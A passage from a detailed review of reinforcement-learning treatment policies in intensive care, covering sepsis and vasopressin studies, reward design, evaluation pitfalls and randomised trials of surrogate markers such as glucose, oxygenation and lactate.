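The sepsis experiment used 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III, with 4,917 deaths within 90 days. The team trained on 80% of the stays and tested on 15%. The baseline was conservative Q-learning with a reward based only on mortality, run at three levels of caution (α). The pruned version used the same learner at the lowest level. The scores are weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates, with standard errors over ten training runs. The team did not discount rewards, so each score converts directly into a death rate,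 shown in the third column.

| Method | WIS score | Implied mortality | Same choice as doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 51.9 | 24% | – |
| Mortality only, α = 0.001 | 14 ± 18 | 43% | 10.4% |
| Mortality only, α = 0.005 | 35 ± 21 | 33% | 18.6% |
| Mortality only, α = 0.01 | 26 ± 25 | 37% | 26.2% |
| Pruned, β = 20 | 32 ± 12 | 34% | 11.3% |
| Pruned, β = 40 | 41 ± 15 | 30% | 15.6% |
| Pruned, β = 160 | 66 ± 19 | 17% | 22.1% |

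The strictest version scores 14 points above the doctors' policy. Shirali and colleagues call it superior, but the lead is smaller than its standard error, and the other two pruned policies score below the doctors. The comparison with the baselines is more promising, because pruning scores higher at similar levels of agreement with doctors. But its lead of 31 points over the best baseline is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. These standard errors also cover only the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the usual shortage of patients whose treatment matched the policy.

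The team's second measure was how well the Q-values separated patients who died from those who lived. For the baseline, mortality was 22.6 to 24.6 percentage points higher in the quarter of steps with the lowest Q-values than in the quarter with the highest. For pruning, the gap was 24.2 to 25.2 points, so the methods differed very little. A network could also do well on this measure by identifying very ill patients, even if it could not predict which treatment would help them.

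How much the method removed is easier to establish.

| β | Treatments left out of 25 | Doctors' actual choice still available |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| 40 | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| 160 | 4.1 | 49.4% |

The highest-scoring version excluded the treatment doctors gave in half of all steps. It kept that treatment in the other half, which is well above chance, as Shirali and colleagues point out; 4.1 treatments chosen at random would include it 16% of the time. But random selection is a weak baseline, because doctors mostly use a few common doses. In the AI Clinician's test data, the five options without a vasopressor would have covered as large a share of doctors' choices as the 11.6 options left by moderate pruning did here.

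The discarded treatments were mainly extreme doses and combinations that the team considers incoherent, such as a high vasopressor dose with little fluid. Many doctors would also rule these out for a typical patient. But a patient in shock who has already received too much fluid may need a high vasopressor dose with little additional fluid.

### A treatment that looks bad before it helps

Shirali and colleagues don't prove a theorem about survival, or about how often the best treatment stays in. They offer two informal arguments.

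One concerns phase 1's estimates. With five rewards, the best treatment at the next step depends on the weights. The team therefore draws one set of weights, favouring sets under which the doctors' recorded choice looks good, and assumes that the next treatment will suit those. If â is the best next treatment for the drawn weights, then for any other weights w

$$\max_{a'} w\cdot Q(s',a')\ \ge\ w\cdot Q(s',\hat a)$$

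so the estimate can only be too low. This holds for large β, and only if the next state's Q-values are themselves right. An estimate that is too low is not harmless here, because it can get a treatment discarded. The team replies that this should mostly affect treatments that no weighting would favour.

The method's weak point is that phase 1 could remove a treatment that worsens SOFA and lactate at first but saves lives, before mortality is considered in phase 2. Their other argument partly answers this. Mortality is one of the five rewards in phase 1, so the treatment that is best for mortality should be kept as long as mortality gets enough weight in enough of the draws. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 10. Spread equally over the five rewards, this puts 20% of the weight on mortality on average and almost never more than half. The other 80% goes to SOFA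 and lactate, which each count as two of the five rewards. They report that the results are not sensitive to this choice unless the distribution of weights is very broad or very concentrated.

The lack of discounting provides a further protection, which the paper doesn't mention. A temporary worsening cancels out of the SOFA reward totals, exactly for the one-step changes and almost exactly for the two-step ones. Suppose a patient has a SOFA score of 8. Under treatment X it rises to 11 for a day and then falls to 3, for a total of +5. Under treatment Y it drops to 6 and stays there, for a total of +2. If the network estimates these totals correctly, X scores higher than Y in phase 1.

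But the records stop 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. If the recovery under X comes on day four, the record ends at 11 and the total is −3, so phase 1 will probably discard X even if it saves more lives. A patient who survives because of norepinephrine and still needs it at hour 48 also scores 3 or 4 SOFA points just for receiving the drug. The mortality reward covers 90 days and could have corrected both errors, but it can't restore a treatment that phase 1 has removed. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain in survival can outweigh any marker.

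Researchers could check the pruning by also training the mortality network on all 25 treatments and counting how often pruning removes its first choice. Clinicians could then review those cases. Some of the removed choices would be the ones worth pruning, treatments that looked good only because a handful of patients had survived after receiving them.

### Lactate as a limit

Another way to give a marker a veto is to make it a constraint. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, maximise a reward subject to the condition that lactate stays within 8.5 mmol/L:

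$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T r_t\,dt\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\left(\text{lactate}_t\le 8.5\text{ for all }t\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The reward is the negative of a smoothed SOFA score, minus a penalty for vasopressor use. It contains no term for survival. The program chooses doses of oxygen, vasopressor and fluid, and how long to wait before reassessing the patient, from half an hour to 36 hours.

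With the weighted SOFA and lactate formula, a large enough improvement in SOFA can outweigh a lactate of 12. Under the constraint, no improvement in SOFA can make up for exceeding the lactate limit, although α allows a small share of patients to exceed it. Differences in lactate below the limit don't count, so 8.4 is as good as 1.0. The designer chooses a limit instead of a weight, which is easier for doctors to discuss because it is in units they use every day.

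A constraint also differs from pruning because it sets a fixed limit, which can be impossible to meet. For example, a patient who arrives with a lactate of 10 has already exceeded the limit, and the evaluation by Wang, Kawano and colleagues counts breaches only from hour 20 onwards. Pruning compares treatments with one another, so it always leaves at least one, even if all of them are bad.

Unlike Shirali and colleagues, they prove a guarantee. If the program checks lactate only when it reassesses the patient, lactate could exceed the limit between checks. Their theorem therefore requires a safety margin at each check, at least as large as the furthest the patient's state could drift before the next one. With K checks, the chance of failing this stricter condition must be at most α/(2K) at each check, which is about 0.6% for α = 10% and eight checks. The proof assumes limits on random disturbances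 and a known bound on how fast the state can drift. Further theorems extend the result to policies learned from a finite set of records, under extra statistical conditions.

The experiments don't use the margin from the theorem, because it made training unstable. The team used a constant margin instead, for example by training towards a limit of 3.5 to enforce a limit of 8.5. They argue that this margin is large enough to serve the same purpose, but don't verify that it satisfies the theorem.

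The policies were tested in a simulator built from one patient's records. The table compares a constrained learner (CPO) with a closely related one without the constraint (TRPO), each making eight decisions over 96 hours.

| Learner | Timing of decisions | Mean SOFA | Mean lactate (mmol/L) | Simulated stays within the limit after hour 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Chosen by the program | 7.85 | 6.23 | 100% |
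| TRPO | Chosen by the program | 8.59 | 9.75 | 3.2% |
| CPO | Equal intervals | 8.15 | 8.53 | 0.6% |
| TRPO | Equal intervals | 8.08 | 8.54 | 0.2% |

When the program could choose its timing, the constraint made a large difference, and SOFA scores also improved. At equal intervals, the constrained policy broke its limit in more than 99% of simulated stays, which shows that including a constraint in the problem doesn't ensure that the learner will satisfy it.

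Wang, Kawano and colleagues have doubts about their own lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L. Doctors consider lactate abnormal above 2 mmol/L, and mortality is significantly higher above 4, so the limit allows patients to be very ill. The team also says that the differences in SOFA are modest and may not mean better outcomes.

A more serious problem is that the simulator doesn't track blood pressure. Its patient state consists of two oxygen measurements, bilirubin, alertness, urine output and lactate. In its physiological equations, vasopressor only raises lactate and reduces urine output. A neural network adjusts those equations to fit the patient's data, but it can't add the drug's intended benefit, which is to raise blood pressure. The reward also penalises vasopressor twice, once directly and once through SOFA. In the runs with twelve decisions, both constrained policies kept the dose close to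 zero. A patient in septic shock could have dangerously low blood pressure under such a policy without breaching the lactate limit in this simulator.

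## Vasopressin in septic shock: a mixed reward checked against records from 227 hospitals

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) returns to adding markers and survival together in one reward. The researchers compared the resulting policy with deaths in 227 hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. They wanted to know when a patient already on norepinephrine should also get vasopressin, a hormone that raises blood pressure by a different route. Guidelines suggest vasopressin as the second drug when norepinephrine isn't enough, but there is little evidence on timing. According to Medscape's *Vasopressin May Promote Lower Mortality in Septic Shock*, the 2021 guidelines say only that their authors usually start it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min.

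### One decision an hour

The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, 44% of whom died in hospital. They kept another 628 Californian patients for an internal check. The external check used 10,217 patients: 3,056 from MIMIC-IV, 910 from a database covering 208 hospitals, and 6,251 from 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania. About 41% of the patients in the external check died.

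Each record starts one hour after the onset of shock and runs in one-hour steps for up to 120 hours. It ends sooner if the patient dies, leaves intensive care or has been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. At each step, the policy uses 14 measurements to decide whether to start vasopressin, but it doesn't set the dose or decide when to stop.

The paper's main text names the components of the reward, but their coefficients are in a supplement. *OVISS*, a review on the intensive care research website The Bottom Line, lists them as follows.

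| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Death in hospital | −20, at the last step |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure rises from below 65 mmHg to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

A record stops when the patient recovers, so the hourly points for survival can give a patient who dies late a higher score than one who recovers early. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the markers, a patient who recovers by hour 24 earns about 21 points, while one who spends 120 hours in shock and then dies earns about 64.

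The list also has no penalty for a worsening marker. If SOFA rises and then falls back, the fall earns points and the rise loses none, so the cycle produces a net gain, as it did with the older lactate term. Because the reward at each step covers the next several hours, a single fall can earn points at several steps in a row, which The Bottom Line criticises as double-counting.

### What the rule recommended

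The trained policy, which the team calls a rule, would give vasopressin to far more patients than doctors did. The lower four rows of the table show medians from the external data at the time vasopressin starts.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

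The difference in hours is small, and in MIMIC-IV the rule would have started vasopressin later than doctors did (5 hours against 4). The main change is that most patients who never received the drug would get it under the rule.

Under WIS, the rule scored 31 points more than the doctors (95% interval 15 to 52). The team also reports a difference for each component: 35 for norepinephrine dose, 32 for blood pressure, 29 for mortality, 28 for SOFA and 25 for lactate. All five intervals lie above zero, but the differences add up to 149, so they can't be parts of the 31-point total on a common scale. Preventing every death in the external data would reduce death penalties by only about 8 points per patient. The 29 for mortality must therefore include the hourly survival points or use some other scale, and readers can't convert it into lives saved. In the internal Californian check, the overall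 difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129.

WIS gives most weight to patients whose treatment matched the rule throughout. Doctors and the rule both started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour in only 338 of them. If those figures describe the external data, subtraction gives another 509 patients who never received vasopressin and for whom the rule never recommended it. That makes about 850 complete matches, or 8% of the total. This share is much larger than Gottesman and colleagues had, mainly because this rule makes only a yes-or-no choice. However, more than half of the matched patients never received vasopressin, the drug being studied.

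Besides using WIS, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared outcomes between patients whose doctors acted as the rule recommended in a given hour and patients whose doctors did not, weighting the records to balance the measured differences between them. Agreement with the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91) and 53% lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support. The odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

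Agreement with a policy was misleading in Tan and colleagues' sepsis comparison, partly because less ill patients tend to match a policy that recommends low doses. Here, that bias should mostly run the other way, because the rule recommends more treatment than doctors gave and doctors tend to add vasopressin for sicker patients. If severity alone explained the result, agreement with the rule should be associated with worse outcomes. This makes the association harder to dismiss than most of those in earlier sepsis studies.

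### How far the result depends on the design

The team repeated the analysis with other settings, which few of the earlier sepsis studies did. Several of the changes weakened the result.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Adjusted for hospital and unit, Pennsylvania only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
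| Two-hour steps | Not significant; no figure in the main text |
| Equal weights in the reward | Not significant; no figure in the main text |

Kalimouttou and colleagues say the last analysis gave every component of the reward the same weight. The Bottom Line says it gave equal weight to everything except mortality, and that the rule then no longer had a better reward than the doctors. In both accounts, SOFA goes from three times the weight of the other markers to the same weight. Because the result was non-significant, the benefit may have vanished or only become less certain, but the change suggests that the weights matter. The Bottom Line considers them arbitrary and not based on what patients prefer.

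The team also tried to estimate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to produce the result by itself. The usual measure is the E-value. When deaths are common, the first step is to take the square root of the odds ratio, which turns 0.81 into a risk ratio of about 0.90. Its inverse is 1.11, and the E-value is

$$E = 1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times(1.11-1)}\approx 1.46$$

A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement and survival by a risk ratio of at least 1.46. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, the threshold is 1.27, which would be enough to make the result non-significant. The records didn't include where the infection was or how soon doctors brought its source under control, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

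The team also ran two checks for associations that shouldn't exist. The first tested whether agreement with the rule was linked to dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It wasn't, but this is a weak test of confounding, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both. The second replaced the rule with a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with that policy was not linked to survival (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result is more reassuring, because if attentive hospitals both gave vasopressin early and saved more patients in other ways, the two-hour policy should have looked beneficial too.

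The team also compared the learned rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and all three were associated with worse survival. But these rules start vasopressin only when the patient is very ill or has been in shock for 12 hours, so the comparison doesn't show whether a simple rule that starts it at a low norepinephrine dose would do as well as the learned one.

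The study may also have misaligned its data in time. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes work by Tang and colleagues, who found this problem in most reinforcement learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including some of their own. For example, a program might pair the average blood pressure over an hour with a drug that doctors started halfway through that hour, and so treat some of the drug's effect as part of the patient's condition before treatment. Test data with the same misalignment would hide the error. In simulations, the flawed systems recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. Emory University doesn't say whether OVISS has this problem, but OVISS averages measurements and doses within each hour, so it would be worth checking which hour's measurements go with which decision.

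### A drug that the score doesn't count

Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the original 1996 version of SOFA, which gives points for norepinephrine but none for vasopressin. Their main text doesn't mention converting vasopressin into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. If they made no such conversion, replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin raises the reward even when the patient is no better. This is an inference from the scoring rules, and the main text doesn't discuss it.

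In this invented example, a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg on norepinephrine at 0.14 µg/kg/min, the typical dose at which the Californian doctors added vasopressin. A standard low dose of vasopressin is assumed to raise blood pressure as much as 0.06 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Doctors start vasopressin at hour 4 and gradually reduce the norepinephrine, so the pressure stays at 70. Lactate and every other measurement also stay the same. In the table, the reward is assumed to compare each hour's value with the value at the end of the four- or six-hour window.

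| Hour | Norepinephrine without vasopressin | Norepinephrine with vasopressin | SOFA circulation points with vasopressin | Extra reward from adding vasopressin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 4 | +3 for SOFA, +1 for dose |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 4 | +3 for SOFA, +1 for dose |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 3 | +1 for dose |
| 7 and later | 0.14 | 0.08 | 3 | 0 |

Adding vasopressin earns 9 points before discounting, nearly half the penalty for a death, although the patient's circulation needs as much support as before.

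The SOFA points depend on the norepinephrine dose crossing a threshold. If the dose falls from 0.40 to 0.34, the circulation score stays at 4 and the drop earns only the points for a lower dose. The reward for swapping drugs is therefore largest when norepinephrine is a little above 0.1. The rule starts vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than doctors do, with a median of 0.20 against 0.37, as expected if it had learned to earn these points. But the same would happen if vasopressin worked best in milder shock.

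The definition of recovery has a similar gap, because a record ends after 12 hours without norepinephrine even if the patient is still on vasopressin. This works against early vasopressin, because the hourly points stop when the record ends.

Other evidence on whether the rule exploited the swap is mixed. The WIS difference was largest for norepinephrine dose, and the rule's advantage was no longer significant once SOFA counted for less. But the WIS estimates also favoured the rule on mortality and lactate, which swapping drugs would not automatically improve. A direct test would be to remove the norepinephrine term and SOFA's circulation component, retrain the policy and see how many of the 87% would still get vasopressin. *Effect of Early Adjunctive Vasopressin Initiation for Septic Shock Patients*, which estimates the effect of starting the drug within six hours, already leaves the circulation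 component out of its SOFA score. SOFA-2, which appeared after OVISS, does count vasopressin.

### The same dependence in MedGym

A benchmark from 2026 has the opposite bias. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built simulated sepsis patients much like the one in their experiments with a lactate limit. The reward at each moment is

$$b(x,u) = -\text{SOFA}(x,u)-\lambda\,\text{Vaso}(u)$$

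where x is the patient's condition, u is the treatment and λ sets the size of an extra penalty on vasopressor dose. The formula makes the dependence explicit, since SOFA is a function of treatment as well as condition. The team scores the circulation only by vasopressor dose, with thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 µg/kg/min, and smooths the steps between them. If each threshold is worth one point, as in SOFA, cutting the dose from 0.12 to 0.04 improves the score by about two points immediately, and the second term adds to the gain.

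This reward discourages the drug that the score includes, while the OVISS reward can favour one that is left out. MedGym's sepsis version, like the earlier simulator, doesn't track blood pressure.

Wang and colleagues also use this SOFA score to compare policies. With decisions at fixed intervals, policies trained on a model of the individual patient averaged 6.41, compared with 7.96 for policies trained on a model of the whole population. Some of that 1.55-point difference could come from lower vasopressor doses rather than healthier organs.

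The reward for MedGym's second set of patients, who have dangerously low blood pressure, doesn't use SOFA and avoids most of this. It gives 1 point for a mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg, and less outside that range. It then subtracts 0.8 times the square of the vasopressor dose, measured as a share of the maximum, and a penalty for lactate above 2 mmol/L. A patient at 55 mmHg with normal lactate and no drug scores 0.36. If half the maximum dose raises the pressure to 65, the score becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.80, so treatment raises the reward, but using more drug than necessary lowers it. The dose is in norepinephrine equivalents, a conversion OVISS could also have used, so exchanging one vasopressor for another at an equivalent dose doesn't change the reward.

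### What the randomised trials found

Randomised trials offer a check on all this because they have tested replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin in real patients. The Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial (VASST) enrolled 778 patients who were already on norepinephrine. According to NEJM Clinician, one group received low-dose vasopressin and the other received more norepinephrine, and neither doctors nor patients knew which. The vasopressin group needed significantly less additional norepinephrine, but 28-day mortality did not differ significantly. Under the OVISS reward, the lower norepinephrine doses would have earned points, and some patients would also have earned points for their SOFA scores.

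Vasopressin may have helped patients with less severe shock. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that, among patients who needed less than 15 µg/min of norepinephrine, 26.5% of the vasopressin group died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the others. For a 75 kg patient, 15 µg/min is 0.2 µg/kg/min, the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this as support. However, the test for whether the effect differed between less and more severe shock gave a p-value of 0.10, so the difference could easily be chance.

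The VANISH trial (Vasopressin vs Norepinephrine as Initial Therapy in Septic Shock) compared the two drugs in about 400 patients, most of whom had already started norepinephrine. It found no difference in 28-day mortality or in days free of kidney failure, although fewer patients on vasopressin needed dialysis or similar support. The OVISS rule was also associated with less use of such support, so VANISH gives that finding some backing. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* notes that VANISH was too imprecise to exclude a clinically important effect. Medscape also describes a third trial, published only as an abstract at the time, in which vasopressin reduced 28-day mortality from 42.3% to 34.0% among 387 patients on low doses of norepinephrine.

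Together, the trials are compatible with a modest benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to interpreting AI studies, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. It concludes that the OVISS benefit is larger than expected and advises caution. The hourly odds ratio of 0.81 can't be converted exactly into deaths per patient, but if it applied to a whole stay, mortality would fall from 41% to about 36%. That is a risk ratio of 0.88, near the most favourable end of the pooled interval.

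A commentary published by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), calls the study "outstanding and well-designed" and says it supports an earlier analysis of MIMIC records that linked vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses to lower mortality. But OVISS used MIMIC-IV for part of its testing, so the two findings aren't fully independent. Lesnick, summarising the study for other doctors, finds it interesting but not enough to change his practice.

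A much larger trial, Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR), has since directly tested starting vasopressin earlier. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between two strategies every month. According to PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial*, one strategy recommended vasopressin once the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended it only at 0.4. Doctors could still decide differently for individual patients.

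HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) gives results for 3,959 patients. Mortality at 28 days was 31.8% with the lower threshold and 33.0% with the higher one. Patients had typically reached a dose of 0.14 µg/kg/min before starting vasopressin with the lower threshold and 0.34 with the higher one, a gap slightly larger than the one between the OVISS rule and doctors. The median number of days without dialysis or similar support was the same in both groups.

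This is evidence against a large benefit from simply starting vasopressin at a lower dose, but it doesn't rule out a small one. With about 2,000 patients in each group, chance could shift the difference in mortality by roughly 3 percentage points either way. The lower threshold also raised vasopressin use by only 25 percentage points among the patients it was most likely to affect, whereas the OVISS rule would raise it by 56. VASSPR applied fixed thresholds, so it didn't test whether a program can pick out the patients who would benefit.

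No trial appears to have begun treating patients by the OVISS rule. In December 2025, HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the researchers planned to introduce the model in clinical settings. A pilot trial at the Cleveland Clinic, listed in MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients to Early or Late Adjunctive*, uses prompts in the electronic record to suggest early or standard vasopressin. The prompts depend only on the norepinephrine dose, which is 10 to 20 µg/min in one group and 20 to 35 µg/min in the other.

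## Trials that treated patients by the marker

An intermediate reward assumes that a treatment that improves the marker also helps the patient. The vasopressin trials gave some reason to doubt this, because the drug reduced the need for norepinephrine without clearly reducing deaths. Trials on glucose, oxygenation and lactate test the assumption more directly, because doctors in one group aimed for a target value or used a method known to shift the marker.

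### Predicting deaths and predicting the effect of a treatment

Suppose a blood test divides 1,000 patients into 500 with a high value, 40% of whom die, and 500 with a low value, 10% of whom die. The test predicts death well. Three hypothetical drugs each lower the value in half of the patients with a high one.

| | Patients with a high value | Deaths among them | Patients with a low value | Deaths among them | All deaths |
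|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 | 200 (40%) | 500 | 50 (10%) | 250 |
| Drug A treats the illness | 250 | 100 (40%) | 750 | 75 (10%) | 175 |
| Drug B changes only the test result | 250 | 100 (40%) | 750 | 150 (20%) | 250 |
| Drug C does the same and has a fatal side effect | 250 | 110 (44%) | 750 | 180 (24%) | 290 |

A reward for lower test values would score all three drugs the same, although A prevents 75 deaths and C causes 40. The test still predicts death in every row, so a correlation between marker and survival, such as the one used to select medR's reward, can't distinguish A from C.

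A marker is a useful surrogate for death only if treatments that improve it more also prevent more deaths. To check this, researchers have to compare deaths among similar patients with and without the treatment, most reliably in a randomised trial.

### Glucose

High blood glucose is common in intensive care, and patients who have it die more often. By 2009, many professional organisations recommended using insulin to bring it close to normal, although trial results had conflicted. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, which randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a glucose target of either 4.5 to 6.0 mmol/L or 10.0 mmol/L or below.

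| | Tight target | Looser target |
|---|---|---|
| Received insulin | 97% | 69% |
| Average glucose (mmol/L) | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia (2.2 mmol/L or less) | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Died within 90 days | 27.5% | 24.9% |

The tight target moved the marker as intended, but about one extra patient died for every 38 treated that way (odds ratio for death 1.14, 95% interval 1.02 to 1.28). Time in intensive care, on a ventilator and on dialysis or similar support did not differ significantly between the groups.

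Severe hypoglycaemia is the most obvious explanation for the extra deaths, but it may not account for all of them. To do so, it would have to have killed about two in five of the additional patients who had it, which is a high proportion. If something else contributed, adding a penalty for low readings would not fully fix a glucose reward.

The trial compared two targets, so it doesn't show that very high glucose is harmless. Most patients in the looser group also received insulin. Staff knew each patient's target, which could have influenced other decisions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a reward that keeps rising as glucose falls from 8 towards 6 mmol/L in critically ill patients.

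### Oxygenation

In the 1990s, doctors disagreed about how large a breath a ventilator should deliver to patients with ARDS. The ARDS Network (2003), a group of American researchers, later told federal research regulators that larger breaths maintained blood gases and comfort better. Smaller breaths often compromised both, but some doctors thought they would spare the lungs from overstretching.

The network had tested the two approaches in *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). Patients started on breaths of either 12 or 6 ml per kg of predicted body weight, and the 6 ml group also had a lower cap on airway pressure. The network stopped the trial after 861 patients because mortality was 39.8% with the larger breaths and 31.0% with the smaller ones. Patients on the smaller breaths also averaged 12 of the first 28 days alive and off the ventilator,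 compared with 10 for patients on the larger breaths.

Relias Media's *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volume Reduces ARDS Mortality* reports that patients on smaller breaths died less often but had a lower PaO2/FiO2 ratio, averaging 158 mmHg on the first day against 176 in the other group. Blood oxygen was similar in the two groups on days 1 and 3, but patients on smaller breaths needed more inspired oxygen and higher PEEP to achieve it. A program rewarded for a higher ratio would have favoured the larger breaths, which resulted in roughly one extra death for every 11 patients. VentAI, which was rewarded only for survival, moved towards smaller breaths.

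This trial shows that a treatment's harm to the lungs can outweigh the benefit of improving the ratio. It changed the size of the breath and the limit on pressure together, and did not set out to test oxygenation as a target. It also does not show that low blood oxygen is safe, because doctors kept blood oxygen within the same range in both groups.

Other ways of raising oxygenation have also not reduced mortality. *Setting the optimal positive end-expiratory pressure* reviews trials of two tables that doctors use to match positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) to inspired oxygen. The table with higher PEEP improved oxygenation, but several studies found no difference in mortality between the two.

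*Inhaled nitric oxide for acute respiratory distress syndrome in adults* found that the gas, which widens blood vessels in the parts of the lung that air reaches, raised the PaO2/FiO2 ratio by an average of 15 mmHg across eight trials. In the three trials that reported dialysis or similar kidney support, 31% of patients given the gas needed that support, compared with 20% of the others. A policy that gave nitric oxide would earn a reward for improving lung function, even though the harm appeared in the kidneys. A commentary, *Inhaled nitric oxide and acute kidney injury*, lists this among several cases where correcting an abnormal measurement did not help critically ill patients, including blood transfusion to raise haemoglobin.

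One problem is that the ratio depends heavily on ventilator settings. *Prognostic factors in the acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports that, in a study of 452 patients, the ratio separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients much better when doctors measured it on standard settings. A reward could also use standardised readings, but hospital records rarely contain them, and better prediction would not show that raising the ratio helps patients.

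### Lactate

Jansen and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 348 intensive care patients in the Netherlands to treatment that either was or wasn't guided by their lactate levels. *Clinical use of lactate monitoring in critically ill patients* describes the protocol, which lasted eight hours. In the lactate group, doctors tried to lower lactate by at least 20% every two hours and to keep the oxygen saturation of blood returning to the heart above 70%. If saturation was normal but lactate wasn't falling fast enough, they gave a drug that widens blood vessels. In the control group, the only lactate value doctors saw was the one taken on admission.

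Jansen and colleagues reported that 33.9% of the lactate group died in hospital, against 43.5% of the control group. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.067). *The value of blood lactate kinetics in critically ill patients* reports that it became significant after adjustment for risk factors chosen in advance, with a hazard ratio of 0.61 (0.43 to 0.87).

The trial is better evidence for letting doctors see lactate than for rewarding a program when lactate falls. *Lactate is THE target for early resuscitation in sepsis* reports that lactate followed the same course in both groups, even though doctors in one group couldn't see it. If the survival benefit is real, something other than lower lactate must have caused it. The lactate group received about 500 ml more fluid during the eight hours and over a litre less during the rest of the first three days, and more of its patients received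 nitroglycerin to widen small blood vessels. The lactate term in the 2017 sepsis reward would have scored the two groups about equally, so it would not have rewarded whatever helped.

*Early lactate-guided therapy in cardiac surgery patients* (Sundin, Almeida and colleagues, 2014) used almost the same target after heart surgery. Doctors in the lactate group gave more fluid and more dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart beat more strongly. In both trials, the target changed treatment, but lactate did not differ significantly between groups. Complications in the heart surgery trial were somewhat more common in the lactate group (11% against 7%, p = 0.087), and its patients stayed in intensive care for 3.5 days instead of 2.4.

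A later trial in septic shock, by Zhou and colleagues, found much higher survival when treatment was guided by lactate than when it was guided by oxygen saturation. Thomas-Rüddel and Bauer (2017), in *Limited evidence to recommend lactate kinetics-guided therapy*, doubt that the targets caused the difference. The protocol used the targets only to decide on transfusions and on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, and the groups received those treatments equally often. The result would also have lost statistical significance if a single patient had had a different outcome.

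ANDROMEDA-SHOCK (2019) compared lactate with a much simpler sign, capillary refill time. A doctor measures it by pressing on a fingertip until it turns pale and counting the seconds until the colour returns. For eight hours, doctors treating 424 patients with septic shock aimed either for a normal refill time or for lactate that was normal or falling by 20% every two hours. Within 28 days, 34.9% of the refill group and 43.4% of the lactate group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.75, but its confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.02 just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The refill group had a SOFA score one point lower after three days and had received about 400 ml less fluid in the first eight hours.

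One plausible explanation is that refill recovers within minutes while lactate takes hours, so doctors who wait for lactate to fall keep giving fluid that the patient no longer needs. A program rewarded for each fall in lactate could learn to do the same. But every patient in the trial had a target, so it can't show whether treating by lactate is better or worse than having no target. If refill is a good guide, treating by lactate could be worse than treating by refill and still be better than no target.

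ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) used a different control group, comparing treatment guided by refill with usual care in 1,467 patients. The main result was a win ratio, calculated by pairing every patient in one group with every patient in the other. If only one patient in a pair survived, that patient won. Otherwise, the one with fewer days of organ support won, and if those were equal, the one with the shorter hospital stay. The refill group won 16% more pairs than it lost (interval 2% to 33%).

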